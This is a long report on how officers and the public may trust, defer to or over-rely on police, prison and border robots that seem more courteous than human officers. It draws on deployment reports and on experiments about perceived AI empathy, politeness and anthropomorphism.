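# Trust, deference and over-reliance when a machine seems more humane than human officers

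## The machines, the officers and the terms

Police forces, prisons and border agencies have begun to use robots and other AI systems alongside officers, and in a few places instead of them. Many of these machines are more consistently polite than officers. Researchers have long studied why people trust automation too much or too little. When a machine in a coercive job seems humane, people may also give its decisions weight only because it is polite. Very few studies have directly tested officers working alongside such robots. Most of the evidence comes from studies of lay volunteers, other professions or machines that don't seem humane, so each finding needs to be read with its participants and type of machine in mind.

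In an invented case, an officer and a humanoid robot stop a man outside a railway station late at night. He has no identity papers, and his account of where he is going changes twice. The officer is at the end of a double shift and has been short with people all evening. The robot has spoken softly to the man, offered to translate and pointed out a bench. The officer is still inclined to write down the man's name and let him go, but the robot, in the same soft voice, recommends detention. The officer hesitates. The robot has been kinder than he has all night, so if even it recommends detention, he thinks he may have missed something.

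The robot's software may have matched the man's face to a warrant. But its soft voice isn't evidence of a match, since a manufacturer could give the same voice to a system that recommends detention for everybody without papers.

### Manner, decision and trust

In this report, an officer is a person with public power to coerce, whether in the police, a prison, a border agency or the armed forces. Judges and caseworkers also make decisions about other people's lives, and research on them is a useful comparison, but they usually work from a file and have more time.

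A person or machine with a humane manner is courteous and patient and expresses concern during the encounter. A humane decision is proportionate and fair and spares people avoidable harm, however it is delivered. The officer at the railway station had the worse manner but, unless there really was a warrant, made the more humane decision.

When he thinks the robot "wants" the man held, he anthropomorphises it slightly, which means he attributes human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. He goes further and idealises it when he supposes that such a kind machine would recommend detention only for a serious reason. To idealise a machine is to credit it with better motives or wider competence than the evidence supports. People can do one without the other, as when someone thinks a parking machine is spiteful and so anthropomorphises it without idealising it.

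Trust is an attitude. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) uses Lee and See's definition, in which trusting an agent means expecting it to help one reach one's goals when one is uncertain and vulnerable. Researchers call trust in a machine calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, but trust can also be too low or too high. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or actions, with or without trust.

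An experiment by Ullrich and colleagues separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They asked 110 lay participants to imagine four weeks on safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day the participants chose between an enjoyable trip out of telephone range and a dull drive to a village from which they could check on the feeding. The robot performed almost without fault until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days. As the good days accumulated, trust rose and the number of checks fell. Skipping a check is reliance and usually goes with trust, but Ullrich and colleagues warn that it is only a proxy for trust, because people also stop checking out of habit.

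Deference is narrower than reliance. It means adopting the machine's judgement in place of one's own because it is the machine's. Suppose the robot reports a warrant, and the officer opens the record, sees the man's photograph and detains him. He has relied on the robot for information but based his decision on the record. If he had detained the man just because the robot reported a warrant, he would have deferred to it. An officer may also rely on a machine without trusting it. For example, he may follow a machine he thinks is useless because his department demands a written explanation from anyone who departs from the machine's advice. Changing his attitude to the machine would not change that reliance.

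Over-reliance means following the machine when one's own judgement, or a further check, would have done better. Trust and deference are not mistakes in themselves, but over-reliance is. One common source of it is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it leaves out, instead of checking other information. For example, an officer who looks only at the people a robot flags may walk past someone lying ill on a bench because the robot did not flag them.

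This could take away the officer's discretion, which is his authorised freedom to choose among lawful courses of action, including leniency. At the station, he could lawfully have held the man or let him go.

### Counting harmful and helpful switches

Psychologists use a simple procedure to measure how advice changes people's judgements. A participant studies a case and records a first judgement, then sees the machine's advice and records a final judgement. If the advice contradicts the first judgement, the participant either keeps that judgement or switches. A switch is helpful if it replaces a wrong judgement with a right one and harmful if it does the reverse.

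The two need separate counts, as a made-up example shows. Suppose officers A and B judge the same 100 old cases, choosing either detention or release in each. Each officer gets 70 right at first, and the machine gets 80 right. The machine disagrees with each officer in 40 cases, of which the machine gets 25 right and the officer gets 15 right.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first judgements | 70 | 70 |
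| Helpful switches (25 possible) | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful switches (15 possible) | 12 | 3 |
| Correct final judgements | 78 | 87 |

A's accuracy rose, but A switched in 80% of disagreements whether the machine was right or wrong. A was not telling good advice from bad, and would have scored 80 by copying the machine every time. A department that looked only at accuracy would miss this and call the machine a success. B accepted good advice just as often as A but rejected most of the bad, and so did better than either the machine or the officer alone. The total number of switches (32 for A, 23 for B) would show only that A followed the machine more often.

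An experimenter can test the effect of a humane manner by keeping the advice the same and varying only how courteously the machine delivers it. If harmful switches increase with courtesy, people are deferring to the manner.

The procedure has limits, which matter more in policing than in most fields. It needs a right answer for each case. When an officer releases someone, later events may show whether that was safe, but when he detains a man who would have done no harm, nothing happens to reveal the error. An answer key also can't settle whether a detention was proportionate. Participants who have just committed themselves to an answer may defend it, so the procedure could understate how far an officer on the street will follow a machine he hears before making up his mind. A switch alone also doesn't show whether the participant deferred or found the machine's reasons convincing. Experimenters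 have to separate those by other means, for instance by attributing the same advice and reasons to a human colleague.

### Adviser, companion, stand-in

How much this matters depends on the machine's role. A machine used as an adviser gives recommendations only to the officer, through a screen or an earpiece. The worry is that he stops checking them and they decide the case in practice, though he formally keeps his discretion. The person he stops sees an ordinary officer and may never learn that a machine was involved.

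A companion works beside the officer in full view. People can compare the two and may think worse of the officer. He may find it awkward to overrule the gentler robot in front of a crowd, and a suspect may accept things from the robot that he would have disputed if the officer had said them. The robot at the railway station was both a companion and an adviser, which is probably the hardest combination to manage.

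A stand-in meets the public alone, so nobody present can overrule it or decide to be lenient. The danger is that people obey a mistaken instruction, or tell the machine more than they would tell a policeman, because it seems kind and harmless.

Officers and members of the public may both defer to the machine, but they give up different things. An officer who defers hands over a judgement that the law entrusted to him, and someone else suffers if the machine is wrong. A member of the public who defers gives up an objection, perhaps to a search or a false accusation.

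### What the machines may decide at the end of 2026

The robots police now use do simpler work than the robots that, some claim, could behave more ethically than soldiers. News accounts of police robots describe none that advises an officer whether to detain someone.

The best-documented machines are in Hangzhou, in eastern China, where 15 traffic robots went on duty on 1 May 2026. According to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), a state-media report, each is 1.88 metres tall, wears a police cap and reflective vest, moves on wheels and uses a large language model to answer questions about directions. When a rider stops over the line, the robot gives what the paper calls a "gentle reminder", asks him to reverse and thanks him for his cooperation. If he ignores three reminders, the system files the evidence and sends it to a police warning centre. A rider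 who hears the courteous voice may well not know about the file. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the robots carry no guns and cannot make arrests, and Popa (2026), in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, also describes enforcement as the job of human officers. The machine determines what looks like a violation, whom to address and when to report, and officers decide what follows.

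The manufacturer, SUPCON, told Reuters that it wants timely reminders to replace punishment after the fact. If the programme works that way, it reflects a humane decision by the people who designed it. The company also says that the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings, that monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines have fallen by over 40%, and that recognition accuracy is above 95%. Reuters could not verify the first two figures, and AsiaOne does not say what the accuracy figure measures. If it means that up to one warning in twenty was mistaken, the robots could have wrongly admonished as many as 8,500 people.

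SUPCON counts nearly 50 such robots in about eight Chinese cities. NDTV Profit (2026) describes traffic robots in Wuhu, Anhui province, that gesture to drivers, identify certain violations and issue voice warnings, and it mentions no power of arrest. In a Changsha pilot, the robot handles routine traffic duty and police officers handle accidents and quarrels, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ρομπότ τροχονόμος στη Κίνα*. Hangzhou has tried out a walking model, the DR02, which reminds people of the rules but issues no fines, according to InternetUA's *Помічники поліції. У Китаї гуманоїдні роботи допомагають регулювати рух* (2026). A robot built on the same platform worked alongside traffic police at the city's marathon on 1 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots join traffic police at China’s Hangzhou Marathon* (2026).

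Police robots in Shenzhen's Bantian area do more than direct traffic. One has directed cars there since 6 March, and Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) reports that the local government hopes to extend such pilots to alcohol checkpoints and evidence collection. By September, humanoids had joined officers on foot patrols in commercial streets, and the area had opened a robotic police station with drones, robot dogs and patrol vehicles. NDTV Profit lists detecting suspicious behaviour among the robots' functions, a much looser category than a missing helmet, which leaves more for the software to classify. Operators in a control centre watch the feeds and can issue commands, according to Dnes.bg's *Роботи полицаи патрулират по улици в Китай*. Fraza's *Роботи-поліцейські почали патрулювати вулиці Шеньчженя* finds no indication that the robots may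 detain people or use force, but says their exact legal limits are unclear.

Dubai's driverless patrol car comes closer to the adviser's role. It uses face recognition and behavioural analysis to flag wanted people, street fights and thefts. Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026) reports that the car alerts an operations room, where officers take over. Such an alert gives an officer a reason to intervene but no reason to be lenient.

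Not all of these machines look gentle. The Singapore prison robot PROTECT weighs about 510 kilograms and carries a loudspeaker device, a dazzling light and irritant spray. The Singapore Prison Service says that an officer sends it to an incident, speaks through it and decides whether to activate these tools. The Straits Times' *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons* reports that the robot cannot yet detect a fight and act on its own, and that three prisons were to test it from October 2026. In Russia, two prison colonies are piloting a patrol robot that automatically records rule breaches and passes on the data, according to CNews' *В России тестируется робот-патрульный, который будет следить за заключенными* (2026). In 2022 Singapore tried out a milder robot at the border, which led travellers from the immigration counter to a further check, according to HTX's *Robotic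 Escort & Security System (RESS) trial at Tuas Checkpoint* (2022).

Singapore also plans to have humanoid robots working by 2028 alongside its Home Team, the agencies for policing, prisons, civil defence and border control. *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* (Sun, 2026) lists cell searches, chemical spills and investigations after explosions among the possible tasks. The minister who opened the development centre wants robots to take the routine, heavy and dangerous work and officers to keep the work that needs empathy, judgement and leadership. This plan leaves the humane part of the job to people, but the public may not see it that way when a polite humanoid stands next to a busy officer.

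Police in Dublin, Ohio, put a Knightscope K5 in a parking garage in July 2025 and retired it in May 2026. The K5 is a wheeled security robot with cameras that record and an emergency button that connects callers to a human operator. Most people who walked past ignored it, according to Gândul's *Autoritățile din Ohio renunță la programul „Robocop*, and Infobae's *El Departamento de Policía de Dublin despidió a un robot patrulla* (2026) reports that nobody pressed the button. In ten months its patrols led to no arrests, citations or police reports, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… cop out*. The robot may have deterred crime, or the garage may have been quiet anyway.

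## Why a machine can seem more humane than an officer

The robot at the railway station seemed kind partly because the officer beside it was tired and curt. Its soft voice might have made little impression beside a patient officer. An explanation therefore has to cover both the machine's conduct and that of the officers people compare it with. It also has to distinguish humane decisions from a humane manner. Roboticists have argued that machines could one day make more humane decisions than soldiers do, while psychologists have tested whether people find a machine's words more compassionate than a person's. The psychologists have much more evidence, but almost all of it concerns words on a screen.

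### Arkin's argument about soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that armed robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Those laws require soldiers, among other things, to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

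Arkin starts from the premise that soldiers often fall short. He cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

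Arkin argues that a robot need not share the causes of this behaviour. In the survey, troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat noncombatants, and engineers can build a robot without anger or fear. A robot also has no need to protect itself. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot first, whereas a commander can let a robot wait and risk losing it. Arkin adds that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He says this was probably a factor when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

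The other premises are about ability. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than soldiers and to combine information faster. But the "daunting problems" he says remain include putting the laws of war into a form that a machine can apply and getting robots to tell combatants from noncombatants reliably. If engineers solve both, robots could do better than soldiers without being perfect, and fewer civilians would die.

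Arkin calls this a hypothesis about future machines. In a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he writes that the goal is attainable "but not soon and not easily". He has in mind robots that assist soldiers in narrowly defined situations. He thought an outright ban premature but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

The argument is more convincing about soldiers than about robots. The survey covers one war, relies on what troops said about themselves and does not compare them with robots. Taking away fear removes one reason for shooting a civilian, but a robot without fear will still shoot a farmer if it mistakes his spade for a rifle. Some of Arkin's own evidence also weakens the argument. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions although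 80% had had the chance. Arkin presents this as a difficulty in getting men to fight, but if the figure is right, their reluctance also spared lives. A robot would not hold back in this way unless somebody designed it to.

A machine could meet Arkin's standard without being pleasant or even speaking. But someone who has heard that robots never lose their temper may assume that a machine with a calm voice already makes the better decisions Arkin hopes for. Philosophers disagree about whether soldiers should hand such decisions to a robot even if it would make them better.

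### More compassionate replies

The best evidence about manner comes from Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. They ran four preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, with 556 online participants in Canada and the United States. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by GPT-4, a language model. They rated the compassion in each reply on a five-point scale and picked the better reply.

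In the first two experiments, the human replies came from five lay people, whom the researchers had selected from ten because they wrote the most compassionate replies. In the last two, they came from five trained volunteer crisis responders at a Toronto helpline. Only some participants saw labels showing who had written each reply.

| Experiment | Human writers | Labels | Participants | AI's lead in compassion (points out of 5) |
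|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected lay people | No | 54 | 0.58 |
| 2 | Selected lay people | No | 98 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Selected lay people | Yes | 99 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis responders | No | 126 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Crisis responders | Yes | 121 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis responders | Yes | 58 | 0.50 |

The lead in the first experiment corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.73. Cohen's d divides a difference by the spread of the scores, and psychologists conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the third experiment, participants who saw no labels preferred GPT-4's reply over the crisis responder's 74% of the time on average (d = 1.02). Participants who saw labels still preferred it 62% of the time (d = 0.47).

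The fourth experiment suggests why. Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more understanding (d = 0.51), more validating (d = 0.59) and above all more caring (d = 1.02). Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe the AI replies as asking for details, summarising what the person had said and acknowledging the person's feelings. The AI's lead was also larger when the person had described a bad experience, which matters for policing because officers mostly meet people who are having one.

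These participants judged the kindness of short texts written to a stranger, whereas crisis responders normally work by telephone and can use their voices. GPT-4's only task was also to sound empathetic. An officer at a roadside has to watch a man's hands, listen to the radio and decide whether to let the man go, all at the same time, and may sound brusque as a result.

Doctors face a similar comparison. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, AI replies were generally as empathetic as physicians' replies or more so in the eight studies that measured empathy, and one of the included studies found no significant difference. The largest gap came from a study in which clinicians who did not know the source rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to questions on an online forum as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'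 answers. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's answers were also longer, and suspect that doctors' competing demands and lack of time were partly responsible.

Police officers who deal with rape victims report the same pressure. In the focus groups behind *A Procedural Justice Theory Approach to Police Engagement with Victim-Survivors of Rape*, officers said that heavy workloads and a lack of support led to burnout and "empathy fatigue". They said they often had little capacity left for victims' needs, even when they had good intentions. A machine doesn't get tired, so understaffing may explain some of its advantage in manner. A police force could reduce that part of the advantage by hiring more officers.

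### Identical words with a human label

A larger set of experiments seems to show the opposite. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described their own emotional situations and received replies written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the replies. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Participants who suspected the supposed human had used AI rated the replies lower.

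When a reply mainly showed that the writer understood the situation, participants valued it almost equally whether it was labelled human or AI, according to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where one of the researchers works. When a reply expressed shared feeling or concern, they valued it more if it was labelled human. Many participants also chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI's immediately. Some waited just to have a person read their story, even though they would get no answer.

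The abstract doesn't report the size of the label effect, but *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* does. Participants rated medical advice as more empathic when the label named a human author than when it named an AI (d = 0.27). They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI no more empathic than advice labelled as AI alone. So if people knew that a machine had written the courteous sentences an officer read out, they might give him no more credit for them than they would give the machine.

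Both sets of findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Rubin and colleagues kept the words the same and changed only the label, so differences in the writing could not affect their results. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared replies with different wording. In their third experiment, GPT-4's lead over the crisis responders was 0.83 points without labels and 0.38 with them. Labels therefore reduced the lead by 0.45 points, but GPT-4's replies were good enough to stay ahead. If better human writing had cut the unlabelled lead to 0.3, the same reduction would have put the human ahead. In an earlier experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, people felt equally heard by an AI and a human when both were accurately labelled. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, calls the influences of wording and labels "dueling effects".

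*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people chose between a human and an AI and then got a reply that really came from that source. They chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time but rated the AI replies higher. This held in the fourth study, where they had written about their own lives.

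The AI's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. It was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote them, but only 0.18 when Wenger and colleagues used the replies by selected lay people and crisis responders from the earlier experiments. Likewise, a courteous robot would probably stand out less beside an officer who is good at talking to people.

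### Low expectations and less fear of judgement

A machine can also benefit from low expectations. In the fourth experiment in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), participants first rated the capacity for empathy they expected, giving AI 2.77 out of 7 and humans 6.18. They then chatted about an upsetting encounter. Everybody talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers told some participants that it was a person. Afterwards participants rated its empathy from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning as empathetic as expected. The average was 72 for the supposed AI and 65 for the supposed human (d = 0.28).

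This is compatible with the preference for replies labelled as human, because a reply can exceed someone's expectations of a machine and still seem less empathic than the same reply from a person. In other experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk, participants who believed the supporter was an AI also worried less about what the supporter thought of them, and felt better as a result.

Neither effect is certain to apply to policing. Raveendhran and Foulk studied minor upsets and remote conversations, and they say their findings may not extend to serious problems or face-to-face meetings. People expect a lot of empathy from humans in general, but many expect little from a police officer, so a courteous officer could surprise them more than a courteous robot would. People also fear what an officer will do, as well as what he may think of them, and a robot can still report a rider even though it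 can't despise him.

### Distrust of officers

Some people have good reason to expect worse treatment from officers than others get. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017), in *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, developed a computational measure of respect and applied it to transcripts of 981 police traffic stops in Oakland, California, from a single month. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones, even after the researchers controlled for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence, and the location and outcome of the stop. White residents were 57% more likely to hear the most respectful remarks, according to Stanford Bio-X, a research institute at the team's university.

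Oakland's police had been under federal oversight for 14 years because of past misconduct, so the gap may differ in size elsewhere. Voigt and colleagues did not ask drivers whether they would have preferred a machine, but they documented a difference in manner that a scripted robot could remove by saying the same sentence to everybody.

Enforcement by robots could still be unequal. If a city put all its traffic robots in Black neighbourhoods, every driver would hear the same polite reminder, but Black drivers would hear it far more often and receive most of the reports. Officers' manner can also change. Camp, Voigt and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training*, used body-camera recordings to study whether training changes how officers talk to drivers.

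Black Americans are also more likely than white Americans to hold negative views of the police, according to a large body of research described in *Do White and Black People Truly View the Police Differently?*, a study of crime hot spots in Baltimore. It is less clear whether the gap is the same for views of police fairness, effectiveness and legitimacy. A person could, for example, think officers are effective and still dread being stopped by one.

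Such distrust can become a preference for machines. Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2025), in *‘To whom am I speaking?’*, cite Miller and Keiser's 2021 work on automated enforcement and unrepresentative police as evidence that some people favour AI where human error and bias are common. Someone who sees few officers from his own community may doubt that they will treat him fairly, and may prefer a camera because it doesn't form an opinion of him.

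Beliefs about motives can also make a machine seem more humane than an officer. Raveendhran and Foulk, citing Bigman and colleagues (2023), argue that people attribute prejudice to humans more readily than to AI because they think only humans have the feelings and social motives behind it. This belief gives people who fear discrimination a reason to prefer an algorithm. But an algorithm without feelings can still treat one group worse than another if its designers trained it on biased records.

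### Aversion to machines that make moral decisions

Many people nevertheless don't want machines to make moral decisions, as Bigman and Gray found in their 2018 paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Wenger and colleagues suggest that the preference for human empathy may be part of a broader aversion of this kind.

The aversion and the attraction may both come from the common belief that AI can reason but can't feel. If a machine can't feel, it can't despise the man it has stopped or take pity on him. Someone who fears contempt could therefore welcome a robot, while someone hoping for leniency could find it unacceptable.

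People's reactions also depend on the task. In a 2018 experiment by Lee, which Bradford and colleagues describe, participants thought algorithms and human managers equally fair at scheduling shifts, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring. Research on policing is similarly mixed. Bradford and colleagues cite one study in which technology at airport security checkpoints made the process seem fairer and more trustworthy. They also cite studies in which people thought automated traffic enforcement less fair than enforcement by officers, even when the machine was more accurate. One explanation is that automated enforcement can treat a driver as an offender without giving him any sign that he is also regarded as a respectable citizen.

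Bradford and colleagues ran an experiment on reporting crime. Participants read an invented online chat in which a victim reported either graffiti or a burglary. The operator was either a human or a chatbot, and at the end the police either promised to send an officer or only recorded the crime. The wording of the chat was the same for both operators, but participants consistently preferred the human and thought the human had explained things more clearly. Their ratings of how well the operator treated the victim and how neutral the decision was did not differ significantly between the two.

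People can consider a chatbot as courteous and neutral as a human and may still prefer the human. A briefing by the Scottish Institute for Policing Research (2024) on this line of research attributes the preference to trust and sensitivity. However, the participants only read about a burglary and had not been burgled themselves. They were also imagining a victim, who wants someone to take the crime seriously. A suspect might care more about avoiding a hostile officer than about finding a sympathetic one.

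### Who idealises the machine, and when

Someone can prefer a machine without idealising it. A Black driver in Oakland who would rather hear a recorded voice than an officer may have judged the officers correctly. He idealises the machine if he also assumes that it chooses fairly whom to stop, or that it wishes him well. None of these researchers measured that assumption, so we can only say where it seems likely.

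A machine is probably most likely to seem more humane than an officer to people who expect officers to be prejudiced, and in short encounters about something routine, such as a missing helmet. These people are comparing the machine with a poor alternative, they expect little warmth from it, and the encounter ends before they can see it make a mistake. When the matter is serious, people have more reason to want someone who can listen to an explanation and change their mind. In the crime-reporting experiment, participants were more satisfied with the process when the crime was less serious, but this was true with both human operators and chatbots.

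Officers would probably idealise a robot in a different way. The officer at the railway station isn't under suspicion and has no reason to fear the robot's prejudice. He hears it being kind to somebody else, much as Ovsyannikova and colleagues' participants read kind words addressed to a stranger. He doesn't need its sympathy, so it may hardly matter to him that the robot feels nothing. He is impressed by the contrast with his own short temper. On a better day he might have been as patient as the robot, and trusted his own inclination to let the man go.

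## How humanlike presentation changes judgements of a machine's decisions

The robot's soft voice may lead the officer at the railway station to imagine that it has a perceptive, well-meaning mind, and to judge its recommendation on that basis. Researchers have good evidence that cues such as warm language make machines seem more humanlike. The evidence that this impression makes people trust a machine's decisions is weaker, because people also respond directly to courtesy and competence. Almost all participants in these studies were lay people who looked at pictures, watched videos or typed to a chatbot.

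### Why people attribute minds to machines

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three causes of anthropomorphism. One is that people reason from the knowledge most readily available to them. They know far more about humans than about robots, so they explain a robot's behaviour as they would a person's until they learn how the robot works. An officer who has had many human partners but doesn't know how a robot works will probably treat a talking robot as a new partner.

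People also anthropomorphise because they want to understand and predict what is around them. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested this in five studies. People anthropomorphised a nonhuman agent more when the researchers made it seem less predictable or gave them more reason to want to master it. A robot that recommends detention without explaining why could therefore seem more humanlike than one that displays the matching warrant, because the officer has to guess the reason and may imagine that the robot had a hunch. Erratic behaviour should reduce his trust in the robot, but it may also make the robot seem to have a mind of its own.

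The remaining cause of anthropomorphism is the wish for company. If the theory is right, an officer who patrols alone with a robot should anthropomorphise it more than one who has colleagues around him. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) links this wish to the need to cooperate and communicate, and cites evidence that people attribute more of a mind to those they like and to members of their own group. Both tendencies might lead officers to attribute more of a mind to a pleasant robot in police uniform, although the researchers did not study officers.

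People can also treat a machine socially without believing that it has a mind. A rider in Hangzhou, for example, may thank a traffic robot out of habit while knowing that it doesn't care. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) describes Nass and Moon's finding that people apply to computers the social rules they use with one another. The extent depends on the social cues available, which can be as slight as a car front that looks like a smile.

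### Polite guards seem fairer

Two researchers at Tel Aviv University came close to testing a humane-seeming machine in a coercive job. In four experiments funded by the US Navy's research office, they asked people to judge a robot guarding the entrance to an office building.

In the first study, 99 American adults looked at eight pictures of a muscular metal humanoid with a neutral face. A caption showed what it said to a visitor, who was a man or a woman of about 20 or about 70. The robot spoke politely in half the pictures and impolitely in the rest. On a five-point scale, participants gave the polite robot 3.52 for friendliness and the impolite one 1.66. They also rated the polite robot as fairer, at 3.20 against 2.41. The impolite robot seemed more intimidating, at 4.27 against 3.31.

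The researchers concluded that participants judged fairness by the robot's politeness rather than by whether it treated everybody equally, because the visitor's age and sex made no significant difference to the ratings. But each picture showed only one visitor, so participants had little besides the robot's manner to judge by. The result is therefore less surprising, but it is just as relevant to policing, because someone stopped at a real checkpoint often sees little else.

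In the second experiment, 118 people rated the politeness of six ways of asking to inspect a bag. The researchers used four of these in the third experiment, in which 101 new participants saw either the robot or a human guard.

| Guard's words | Politeness, second experiment (out of 5) | Fairness, third experiment (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" | 4.62 | 3.80 |
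| "Stop. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" | 2.52 | 2.74 |
| "Hello. Give me your bag for inspection." | 2.16 | 3.05 |
| "Stop! Give me your bag for inspection." | 1.17 | 2.07 |

The guard's demand was the same each time, but participants rated it 1.73 points fairer when it used the most polite wording than when it used the rudest. They also rated it slightly fairer when it said "Hello" and gave a blunt order than when it said "Stop" and asked a courteous question, although the earlier group had rated the order as less polite.

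Participants' ratings of the robot and the human guard did not differ significantly for fairness, friendliness or intimidation. The fourth experiment, with 213 participants, used 12-second animations instead of pictures. Participants rated the polite guard higher than the impolite one for fairness (4.17 against 2.31) and appropriate behaviour (4.25 against 2.11). Whether the guard was a robot or a human again made no significant difference. The researchers saw no sign that people would accept a "tough but fair" robot.

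The robot therefore gained nothing from being a machine, but it got as much credit for good manners as a person would. The researchers didn't ask whether participants thought it had a mind, and participants may have just applied the ordinary social rule that polite people are fair. In practice, the robot's advantage would be its consistency.

The effect of politeness may be smaller outside the laboratory, because each participant saw polite and impolite versions in succession, which made the contrast obvious. The third experiment was also fairly small, so it could have missed a modest difference between robots and humans.

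### A courteous machine and a harsh rule

These results matter most when a machine politely enforces a bad rule. Suppose a city tells a checkpoint robot to search everyone from one poor district and nobody else. The robot greets each person and asks whether they would mind opening their bag. At another entrance, a curt guard searches every tenth visitor. The guard follows the fairer rule, but people who meet both once would probably call the robot fairer.

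The unfairness lies in the pattern of searches, which a visitor can't see from a single encounter. A rude guard may provoke complaints that lead a supervisor to examine the records. If the robot's courtesy prevents those complaints, the unfair rule could last longer.

The Tel Aviv experiments don't show how far this effect extends. The guard only asked to inspect a bag, and participants never saw it refuse entry or detain anyone. Courtesy may matter less when the decision is serious, and a man may even feel mocked if a soft voice orders his detention. The participants also only rated the guard and did not have to obey it, so they were more like the officer at the railway station than the man he stopped.

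### Warmth, competence and claims to feel

Designers can vary a machine's warmth separately from its competence and from what it claims to feel. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, did this with a chatbot and 115 participants, averaging about 21 years old. Participants asked it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and all knew it was an AI.

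For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show low, medium or high warmth and competence, in every combination. For the other 57, they did the same with cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, and affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. A chatbot can only claim to share a feeling. Participants rated each version on seven-point scales. The table shows how much their ratings rose from the lowest level of each trait to the highest.

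| Trait | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | Not significant | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | Not significant |

Competence did most to raise people's trust in the chatbot, although it did not make the chatbot seem more human. This suggests that human-likeness was not the main route to trust. Warmth, which did most to make the chatbot seem human, raised trust by 0.60 points, and 0.54 of those came between the low and medium levels of warmth. A police robot might therefore gain most of the trust that warmth can add from ordinary courtesy, and little more from effusive kindness.

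The result for cognitive empathy is harder to interpret because the instructions raised participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.80 points but their ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31. Participants may have trusted these versions more because they seemed more competent rather than more understanding. Participants also rated the warmest versions 0.40 points more competent than the coldest, although training a language model to be warm can make it less accurate.

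The chatbot seemed more human when it claimed to share a person's feelings, but these claims had no detectable effect on trust. They could affect trust when the decision is a moral one. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, describes a study by Young and Monroe in which people who thought an AI more capable of feeling also trusted its decisions in moral dilemmas more. Deciding whether to detain a man without papers is closer to such a dilemma than to a question about biology. But the finding, as Joo describes it, is a correlation, and people who already approve of a machine's decisions may be more willing to believe it has feelings.

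### Names, faces, voices and gestures

A larger experiment separated three cues that designers often combine. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a human photograph or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and either a friendly or a mechanical writing style. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations.

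The friendly style raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.29 points on a 7-point scale, the photograph raised them by 0.20, and the name made almost no difference. None of the three cues, alone or in combination, significantly changed how much people trusted the adviser's competence or goodwill.

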